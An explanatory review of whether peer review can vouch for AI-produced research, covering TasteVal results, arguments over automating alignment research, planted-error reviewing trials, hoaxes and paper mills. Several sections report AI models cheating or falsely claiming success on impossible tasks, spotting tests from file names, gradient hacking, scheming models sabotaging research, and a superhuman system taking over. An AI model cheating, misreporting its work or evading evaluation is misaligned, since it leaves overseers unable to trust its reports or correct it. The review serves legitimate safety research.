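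A research community can also drift towards seeking approval without any one developer aiming for it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between authors and reviewers. A share *x* of authors write for acceptance, and the rest explore. A share *y* of reviews are quick ones that rely on easily checked signs of quality, and the rest are careful. Writing for acceptance has an advantage of α + β*y* over exploring, and quick reviewing has an advantage of γ + κ*x* over careful reviewing, where β and κ are positive.

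If α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive, the community can settle into either of two stable states: authors explore and reviewers check, or authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim. In the second state, nobody gains by being the first to change. Writing for acceptance becomes the better strategy once *y* exceeds −α/β, and AI tools lower that threshold when they make such papers easier to produce. Liu and colleagues chose their numerical inputs for illustration, so the model doesn't show that any real conference has moved into the second state. It does give a reason to expect that error rates from 2021 will understate the errors in 2026 reviews.

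### Scoring the outcome instead

Another way to evaluate a system is to give it a research problem and measure what its work achieves, without asking anyone whether the write-up is convincing. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the skill of designing experiments and learning from their results this way. They wrote eight new machine-learning tasks in areas such as selecting training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. The AI system under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate Coder agent, the same for every participant, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

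The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result is its score on a separate test set that it never sees. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is how much less computing a system needs than the expert to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours and the system took 20, the system's multiplier is 2.

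Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, doubles about every 15 months.

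This is much better evidence of competence than an accepted paper. Fluent writing can't raise a score on hidden test data. Each model made six attempts at each task and all six counted, so nobody could pick out the lucky ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI auditor search the full records of every attempt for scores obtained by breaking the rules, and they checked what it flagged by hand. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models. On problems of this kind, the best AI systems now outperform strong human experts, so doubts about peer review are not a reason to conclude that AI systems are poor researchers.

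But the tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, and somebody else chose the problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts the model was compared with could see their scores, so its true disadvantage may be smaller. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human ones did either. They also kept the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, which is sensible but means that outsiders can't easily check the results.

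A more important limit is that the score rewards a better product, and a researcher can build one while being wrong about why it works. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Skipping these repeats might do little harm when a hidden test set decides the final score, but it matters much more in a paper whose whole contribution is the claim that one method beats another.

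### Whether the argument condemns human science too

Defenders of blind review can object that if acceptance is such weak evidence, it seems nobody should believe the scientific literature either. Human papers also contain hidden faults, human authors also write for acceptance, and the ratio of 2.8 comes from human reviewers judging human papers.

Sceptics can accept part of this. A newly accepted paper by an unknown human author doesn't deserve much confidence, and experienced researchers tend not to give it much. They mostly trust older work that others have used, because when a laboratory builds on a published method and the method fails, people eventually find out. Suppose that each serious attempt to use an unsound result has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, and that sound results always survive. After ten independent attempts, only about 11 per cent of unsound results would remain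 unexposed, so survival has a likelihood ratio of about 9. Acceptance and survival together would raise the probability that a result is sound from 10 per cent to about 75 per cent, and most of that increase would come from survival. Formal replication also exposes unsound results, and does so more deliberately.

The variety of human reviewers also gives human review some protection. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) responds to the objection that people are biased too, arguing that peer review works partly because it averages diverse and independent judgements. Its argument is about AI reviewers, whose judgements tend to converge, and it is fairly optimistic about using AI to replicate published results.

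Readers also give more credit to a group whose earlier results have held up, so they assign its next paper a higher prior probability of being right. An automated researcher could earn the same credit, and it would be unreasonable to refuse it. But its record has to consist of results that other people have tested, not just papers that were accepted. The record also has to belong to the system doing the work now. A human scientist with twenty reliable papers is largely the same scientist when writing the next one, but a developer may replace the model inside a research system every few months.

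## The view that alignment results need more than expert approval

In most sciences, later use can expose unsound results that got through peer review. In a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this. A developer uses a safety result by releasing a model, and if the result is wrong and the model is dangerous enough, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. They think an unsound result could get past careful human experts even if no AI were trying to deceive them.

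### The plan they criticise

The plan is to use AI to align systems much more capable than people. It starts with an agent that researchers have confirmed is not scheming, meaning it does not strategically pursue a hidden objective. Many copies of this agent work with human researchers on how to align a slightly more capable successor. The evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next model, with agents doing more of the work each time.

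These assessments must be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the models given a 1 per cent chance of scheming should actually be scheming. Small chances of error also add up over the generations. If each assessment independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only about 60 per cent.

The plan could fail because the original agent was scheming and sabotaged the research, or because nobody found a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. A developer who finds no solution at least knows not to go ahead. They are more worried about a developer who has a large body of convincing research, produced by agents with no hidden objective, and is still wrong.

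### Tasks that people judge badly

Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

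Recruiting more peer reviewers doesn't help if their errors are systematic, meaning that they all tend to make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physicists corrected the mistake because experiments could contradict the consensus, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime.

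Alignment research has more tasks that depend on judgment than capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more able. A researcher who wants a model to write better programs can train it, count how many of its programs work, and try again. But nobody can count how often a model would misuse power it has never had, so somebody has to judge how much can be inferred from tests on today's models.

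Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, interpret what the model does and decide what to report. Each choice affects whether the experiment is valid, and a reviewer may not realise that the agent made it.

### Why machine errors may be harder to spot

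Human alignment researchers also make mistakes on the same tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI mistakes will be harder for reviewers to spot.

The best-supported reason is that developers train models on human feedback, which improves the work where people judge well but tends to remove only the errors they notice where they judge badly. In small-scale experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, for example, trained models won more approval without becoming much more accurate. Models also oversell their work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Neither model is current any more. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as agents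 take on work that is harder to verify.

Machines may also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer from the name what the researchers are looking for. This is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but few reviewers would think to check. A model might also recognise a test from the way another model wrote it, since language models can sometimes identify an author from faint clues in a text.

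A third problem is that automated researchers are more alike than human researchers, who have different training and habits and sometimes enjoy proving each other wrong. Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so if one has a blind spot, the rest probably have it too. Agreement among even a hundred copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The volume of machine research also makes review harder. Reviewers with 200 hours a month can spend ten hours on each of 20 papers, but only six minutes on each of 2,000. Results in a larger body of evidence can also depend on one another in more ways.

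Finally, a method for aligning a superhuman system may rest on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns that a model found in vast amounts of data. Even conscientious reviewers would have no way to find the errors in such arguments. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, since it concerns research that nobody has done yet.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure any of these effects. They conclude only that machine research could contain more errors than comparable human research after both have passed human review. Better tools might also help with some of the problems. For example, a model from a different developer might easily notice a revealing file name. But errors could also spread between studies. People now mostly choose the measures of alignment that agents try to improve. If agents start designing these measures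 themselves, a flaw in one will affect every later study that uses it.

### Ten papers and one assumption

A developer can also reach the wrong conclusion by badly combining papers that are all correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how language models behave. A simple calculation shows how much the shared theory can matter.

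Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that the model passed. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model passes half the time if the theory behind the test is right, and always passes if the theory is wrong. The theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so a scheming model passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

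If each paper relied on a different theory, and the theories were right or wrong independently, a scheming model would pass all ten tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25 per cent. If all ten papers rely on one theory, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10 per cent, because the model passes everything whenever that theory is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the remaining risk:

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming, separate theories | Probability of scheming, one shared theory |
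|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

After ten papers, the true risk is about 36 times what the developer would calculate by treating them as independent. Every paper reports its own uncertainty correctly, so reviewers who read them one at a time would have nothing to object to. More papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. Testing the theory itself would be much more useful. Cutting the chance that it is wrong from 10 to 1 per cent would lower the risk after ten papers to about 1.1 per cent.

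In this example, anyone who read all ten papers could see what they had in common. Real dependencies may be less obvious, because they can come from the agents' training, biases the reviewers share, or methods a whole field takes for granted. They can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might reasonably ignore gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, until a model learns to do it and all their conclusions fail at once.

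A developer could simplify the dependencies by relying on just a few key papers. But if an agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Safety engineers have proposed mapping dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. These should help with the dependencies people already know about.

### Training that doesn't rely on approval

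Human approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues look for other ways to train agents for them. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But nobody could confirm this without being able to judge the new tests. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training may not help.

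In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, gave an example of skills and good behaviour failing to carry over from one task to another. Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022, had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models probably generalise better, but Irving thinks developers are relying on this too much.

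The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. A system might split a hard judgement into easier ones, or two models might debate a question in front of a human judge. Some of the smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a strong one. Existing methods also combine the answers in fairly simple ways. Debate, for instance, treats them as steps in a deduction, but in a safety assessment they are probabilities that depend on one another.

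Irving also described a problem that researcher Beth Barnes found at OpenAI when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no way to tell who was right. Irving said nobody has a good solution yet.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

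The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more hopeful analysis in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His immediate aim is to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then have them do a great deal of it. This is a more modest aim than a safety assessment for superintelligence.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a textbook on string theory by working through its claims. Other readers may have to rely on the reputations of the professors who wrote it and on whether other experts reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two kinds of evaluation. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi, but only because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

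The same review may also be weaker evidence that a paper is sound when an AI wrote it. People reading a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith points out that they may not have this evidence about an AI, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

Researchers can still gather evidence about an AI's process. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test whether its skill carries over to the second. The result gives them some idea of how the model will do on the third. They can also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception. A scheming model could distort much of this evidence, so Carlsmith especially emphasizes detecting and preventing scheming.

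### Using checkable work to make the rest safer

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they test predictions against experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it was not conceptual research in this sense, because other physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

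Much alignment research counts as normal science. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated ways. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, vary it and test competing explanations quickly, because the work runs on computers. People have a good record of evaluating such research, but a much weaker one on conceptual questions, which for Carlsmith include safety cases, overall strategies and theories about threats that nobody can test yet.

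The plan is therefore to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. Many of the experiments would use questions that somebody can already answer. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers do better. They could also ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended.

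If a method of oversight works on these questions, there is some reason to trust it where nobody knows the answer, though it is hard to say how much. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, where experts agree less about what is right. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. That estimate can be misleading even when it is based on ten correct papers.

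The two sides largely agree about what to do next. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing oversight on finished research that a model hasn't seen, and on problems that are easy for specialists but hard for everyone else. They propose another test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

### Objections and replies

The most direct reply to Bowkis and colleagues comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they argue that some alignment problems, such as sycophancy and jailbreaking, avoid the difficulty because fixes can be tested against an objective benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. They say others, including scalable oversight, remain hard to supervise.

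This is a good answer for failures that researchers can already describe and measure. People still have to judge whether the benchmark measures what they care about, and whether a good score is evidence about a much more capable model.

Some readers of the paper thought it worried too much about overconfidence. They argued that people who know some machine research is bad, but not which, will discount all of it. The main harm would then be waste, with millions of machine papers changing people's minds no more than thousands of human papers would. That is plausible, but a fixed discount doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. In the ten-paper example, each test on its own multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 1.8. A wary developer might use 1.2 instead. After ten papers, the lower multiplier gives a 14 per cent risk of scheming, which is safely above the correct figure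 of about 9 per cent. But it gives 2.5 per cent after twenty papers and about 0.01 per cent after fifty, while the correct figure stays at about 9 per cent.

Another objection comes from engineering, where people who verify physical systems can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests covered and add new kinds of situation as they discover them. This lets them quantify part of a vague judgement about safety. But measuring coverage doesn't address correlated evidence or establish that a test is relevant to alignment.

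Other critics think the paper understates the difficulty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced complex securities using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Their calculations could be correct and still leave out the possibility that prices would fall. Combining the evidence more carefully would probably not have helped, because all of it came from the same period.

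People also disagree about whether commercial pressure will solve the problem. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate, such as biology and business strategy, and will invest in better ways to evaluate it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* is less optimistic, arguing that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by fairly objective measures such as revenue, but can judge alignment only by fallible human opinion.

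In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving imagined that developers fail 20 per cent of the time at both capabilities and alignment. A capabilities failure gives them a weak model, which they eventually notice and fix, but if they fail to align a superhuman system, it may take over and they can't try again. Carlsmith also warns that evaluation failures may do less harm in other fields, so methods that are good enough for a company's products may not be good enough for alignment.

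### How much can become checkable

Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research despite their warnings. It hopes to rely more on mathematics, because a proof can be checked whether or not anyone trusts its author. Researchers would build a theory, derive predictions and test them by experiment, so a mistaken result would have to pass both mathematical and experimental checks to be accepted.

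The founders don't expect proofs to settle everything, because their theories will be simplified and even a formal proof about them will leave room for experimental tests. Choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the founders think AI systems still lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

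Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much of alignment people can turn into questions with checkable answers. Carlsmith thinks a large part of the work is already checkable and that doing enough of it will make the rest easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues think all of the work, including the experiments, involves judgements nobody can reliably check.

If an AI invented a new training method and no scheming appeared in the resulting models across a long series of experiments, other researchers could confirm every result. Someone would still have to explain why those experiments would have exposed a scheming model, and why the finding should hold for models more capable than those tested. New test questions can provide much of the answer for sycophancy in today's chatbots, but no safe experiment can reproduce a situation in which a system could actually seize power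 if it chose to.

The experiments that both sides propose could narrow this disagreement. If people with AI help keep finding most of the planted errors as the material gets harder for them to judge alone, that would support Carlsmith's plan. If they start missing errors at about the point where their unaided judgement fails, expert approval will be least reliable on the questions where developers most need it.

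## How often reviewers catch errors, hoaxes and manufactured papers

Carlsmith wants to plant errors in research and count the ones people find, and so do Bowkis and colleagues. Medical journals tried this on their own reviewers in the 1990s. These experiments are better evidence about peer review than any hoax, because the experimenters know what is wrong with the paper and see every review, including those from people who weren't fooled.

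### Errors planted on purpose

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a clinical trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 199 made a recommendation: 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted revisions and 15 wanted to accept it. On average, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors. Those who recommended rejection found 39 per cent, and those who recommended acceptance found 17 per cent. About two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

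Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, reports a similar experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The experimenters took a paper the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. Those who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, reports in the editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and that 16 per cent found none.

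The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of weaknesses they found. But reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although this estimate is imprecise. One group received the paper as an ordinary submission and didn't know they were in a study. They did no better or worse than the others, so the low scores are probably not just due to reviewers making less effort in an artificial test.

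The largest of these experiments also took place at the *BMJ*. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers were each due to receive the same three papers during the study. The papers were published reports of randomised trials to which the experimenters had added nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review.

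Sensitivity, the share of real faults that a check detects, was between a quarter and roughly a third for all five test papers:

| Test paper | Major errors planted | Average number found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
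| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Reviewers varied widely around these averages. For the first of the three *BMJ* papers, the number of errors found per reviewer had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been 1.4 at most if all the reviewers had been equally likely to spot any given error and had spotted each one independently. Some reviewers evidently found many errors and others hardly any, so whether a flawed paper gets through depends a good deal on who reviews it.

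Reviewers also found some errors much more often than others. They were best at spotting biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

An earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), gives reasons to treat the error counts with caution. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and some found the original articles online, which might have reassured them or made them look harder for errors. Others may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper, so the counts may understate what they could have found. But reviewers who didn't reject a paper had no such reason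 to stop early, and they found fewer errors than the rest.

### Whether training helps

The 2004 report was mainly about training reviewers. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what the *BMJ* wanted from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received a package of similar material to study at home, and a control group received no training. The second paper arrived two to three months later and the third after about six months.

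| Group | Sensitivity, second paper | Sensitivity, third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 30% |
| Workshop | 33% | 35% |
| Self-taught package | 35% | 37% |

In the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers caught a larger share of the errors in the second paper than untrained reviewers did, by roughly ten percentage points. On the third paper, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled this trial with three others and found that training, mentoring and feedback made no clear difference to the quality of reviews. The four trials gave rather different results, so a modest benefit is still possible. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, with or without training, and it may be hard to find many more errors in that time.

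Training had a more lasting effect on recommendations. For the second paper, 76 per cent of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 92 per cent of those who had used the self-taught package. The gap was about as large for the third paper, when the difference in errors found had mostly gone. Training might have made the reviewers better judges, since these papers deserved rejection, or it might simply have made them harsher, in which case they might have rejected more good papers too. The trial can't show which, because it didn't include any good papers.

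### From errors found to papers stopped

In defence of peer review, most reviewers recommended rejecting these papers, even though they missed most of the errors. The proportion was 59 per cent in the *Annals* experiment and about three-quarters among untrained reviewers of the second and third papers in the *BMJ* trial. One serious error is enough to justify rejecting a paper, so a reviewer doesn't need to find all nine.

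This is a fair point about very bad papers, but Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually see papers this bad. A reviewer has nine chances to notice something wrong in a paper with nine major errors, but only one in a competent-looking paper with a single fatal fault. The second case is probably more relevant to automated research, especially if the developer has already filtered out the papers with obvious problems.

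The effect on a reader's confidence is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Suppose that an unsound paper has one fault, that the reviewers find it with probability *s*, and that they always reject the paper when they find it. If they miss it, they treat the paper exactly like a sound one. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is then

1 / (1 − *s*)

The table applies this to a system whose papers have a 10 per cent chance of being sound. The row for faults of mixed difficulty assumes that half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that any one reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of spotting an easy fault and a 10 per cent chance of spotting a hard one, so the average is still 30 per cent.

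| Reviewers and type of fault | Chance that review finds the fault | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an accepted paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 30% sensitivity | 30% | 1.4 | 14% |
| Three reviewers, faults equally difficult | 66% | 2.9 | 24% |
| Three reviewers, faults of mixed difficulty | 57% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Any number of reviewers, fault not visible in the manuscript | 0% | 1.0 | 10% |

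Three reviewers do considerably better than one, and their ratio is close to the 2.8 from comparing two NeurIPS committees. That agreement is partly luck, since medical reviewers in the 1990s and machine-learning reviewers in 2021 had different jobs. Still, two different kinds of evidence suggest that acceptance is only mildly informative.

Adding reviewers brings diminishing returns. A ratio of 10 requires a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which would take seven independent reviewers if all faults were equally hard to detect, but 16 if half of them were hard. The calculation also favours peer review in one respect, because reviewers don't always reject a paper when they find a serious error. The 15 reviewers who wanted to accept the propranolol paper had noticed, on average, nearly two of its major errors.

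A later experiment suggests that reviewers catch an even smaller share of errors when a paper looks good and reports a success. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented trial report. The versions had the same methods and the same planted errors, but the treatment worked in one and made no difference in the other. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They recommended publishing the positive version 97 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, and they rated the identical methods higher in the positive version.

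An automated alignment researcher looking for ways to reduce sycophancy will mostly write up the methods that appear to work. If reviewers check positive results less carefully, they will be least careful with the papers that a developer most wants to use.

### Hoaxes

Hoaxes are better known than these experiments but much harder to interpret. Usually someone submits a paper they know is worthless to see whether a journal accepts it.

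The most famous hoax appeared in 1996 in *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal that did not use outside reviewers at the time. The physicist Alan Sokal submitted an essay in which he argued, in fashionable jargon, that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. After it was published, he revealed that it was a parody full of deliberate nonsense about physics. The editors hadn't asked a physicist to read it. They later said that they had found it a little odd and had asked for cuts, which Sokal refused to make. The episode shows that the editors of one journal trusted an author with good credentials on a subject they didn't know, but it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch errors.

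For a sting that *Science* published in 2013 as *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, John Bohannon wrote a paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen killed cancer cells, then used a computer to generate hundreds of versions with different chemicals, lichens and cell types. He invented the authors and their institutions. The paper claimed that larger doses had larger effects, but its own graph showed the same effect across a huge range of doses. In another experiment, the untreated cells had not received the same radiation as the treated ones, so comparing them was worthless. A competent reviewer could have found both faults from the paper alone.

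Bohannon submitted versions of a hoax paper to 304 open-access journals. By the time his article about the test appeared, 157 had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, and the rest had not decided or seemed to be defunct. About 60 per cent of the final decisions came without any sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, 70 per cent accepted it. Reviewers mostly commented on layout and language. They commented on the scientific problems in only 36 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

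These alarming results mainly concern one part of publishing. Bohannon drew many of the journals from a librarian's list of publishers suspected of taking authors' fees without doing proper reviews. Of the journals from that list that reached a decision, 82 per cent accepted the paper. The figure was still 45 per cent for journals from a directory that was supposed to exclude such publishers. PLOS ONE examined the paper carefully and rejected it. Bohannon didn't submit to any subscription journals, so the sting can't show whether open-access journals are worse.

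For the "grievance studies" hoax of 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 papers with absurd or unethical arguments and sent them to journals in fields such as gender studies and fat studies. When reporters began asking questions and the group had to stop, journals had accepted seven papers and published four of them. The group had given up on six after rejections, and the other seven were under review, under revision or waiting to be resubmitted. One of the published papers claimed to draw on observations of nearly 10,000 dogs in parks in Portland, Oregon.

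Seven of the 20 papers were accepted, but the acceptance rate per submission was lower than 35 per cent because the group sent rejected papers to other journals. The project also had no control group, such as comparable papers sent to journals in other fields or sincere papers sent to the same journals, so it can't support the hoaxers' claim that these fields are unusually gullible. Lagerspetz (2021) reconstructed the project from its records and found that journals with a higher impact factor were more likely to reject the papers, and that papers supposedly based on data did better than purely theoretical ones.

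How the hoaxers improved is probably more relevant to automated research than their success rate. Their first papers were crude, and journals rejected them. They then studied the literature, revised in response to reviewers' comments, and learned to write papers the journals would accept. Invented data seems to have helped, presumably because reviewers who assume good faith treat data as a reason to believe a paper. An automated system can repeat the same cycle of submission, criticism and revision far more quickly, even if nobody intends a hoax.

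### Nonsense from a template

In 2005, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that writes computer science papers by filling sentence templates with random technical terms. The papers have graphs, references and correct grammar but no meaning. The students submitted one to a conference that they suspected of accepting anything. The organisers accepted it as a "non-reviewed" paper, so, like Sokal's essay, it did not test reviewers. Other people have published nonsense to lengthen their list of publications, with no intention of revealing it.

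Other people then began to submit SCIgen's output as genuine research. In *Duplicate and Fake Publications in the Scientific Literature*, Cyril Labbé and Dominique Labbé (2013) found SCIgen papers by comparing how often each word occurred in different texts. Papers from the same templates have unusually similar vocabularies, so they cluster together. In 2014, the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers, according to The Scientist's *Publisher Retracts Dozens of Studies*.

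In *Prevalence of Nonsensical Algorithmically Generated Papers in the Scientific Literature*, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) later searched the literature more widely for phrases typical of the templates. They found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimated that there were about 75 per million computing papers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and quietly removed 34. The other 197 were still available without warning.

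A computer scientist who read one of these papers attentively would very likely notice that it made no sense, so it is more likely that nobody read them, or that the organisers accepted papers whatever the reviews said. A rate of 75 per million also suggests that most conferences keep such papers out, or that very few people submit them. Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers reviewers have rejected, so we can't use the number published to judge how well reviewers recognise nonsense.

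Other authors disguise copied text by replacing standard terms with synonyms, which gets it past plagiarism software. Examples in Retraction Watch's *plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) include "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. IOP Publishing has now retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings for such phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). One of them contained "shrewd homes", apparently for smart homes. Any specialist who read that phrase should have questioned it, so these papers are good evidence of very weak review at particular conferences. But language models have made this trick unnecessary because they can paraphrase a text in normal prose, which removes one of the signs reviewers could most easily notice.

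### Papers for sale

Paper mills sell places in a paper's author list, and often supply the paper as well. Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, cite an estimate that 400,000 studies have come from paper mills, of which publishers have retracted or corrected only 56,000.

In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) traced papers that paper mills had advertised. They collected offers from more than 200 channels on services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook, then looked for the advertised titles in the conference proceedings of IEEE, a large professional association for engineers. They found matches using software, with some human help. The current version of the study lists 2,062 papers, across 366 proceedings, with titles that match an offer exactly or almost exactly. At the worst-affected conference, these made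 up 23.5 per cent of the papers.

A place as first author cost between $43 and $400, according to 王 (2026), in *创纪录的撤稿*, a Chinese account of a *Nature* news story. By August 2026, IEEE had retracted only 66 of the papers. In the autumn it retracted 1,417 conference papers at once, apparently the largest single retraction ever, which brought the total from the study's list to 1,622. IEEE estimates that the latest batch is less than 0.06 per cent of its conference papers over six years, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*.

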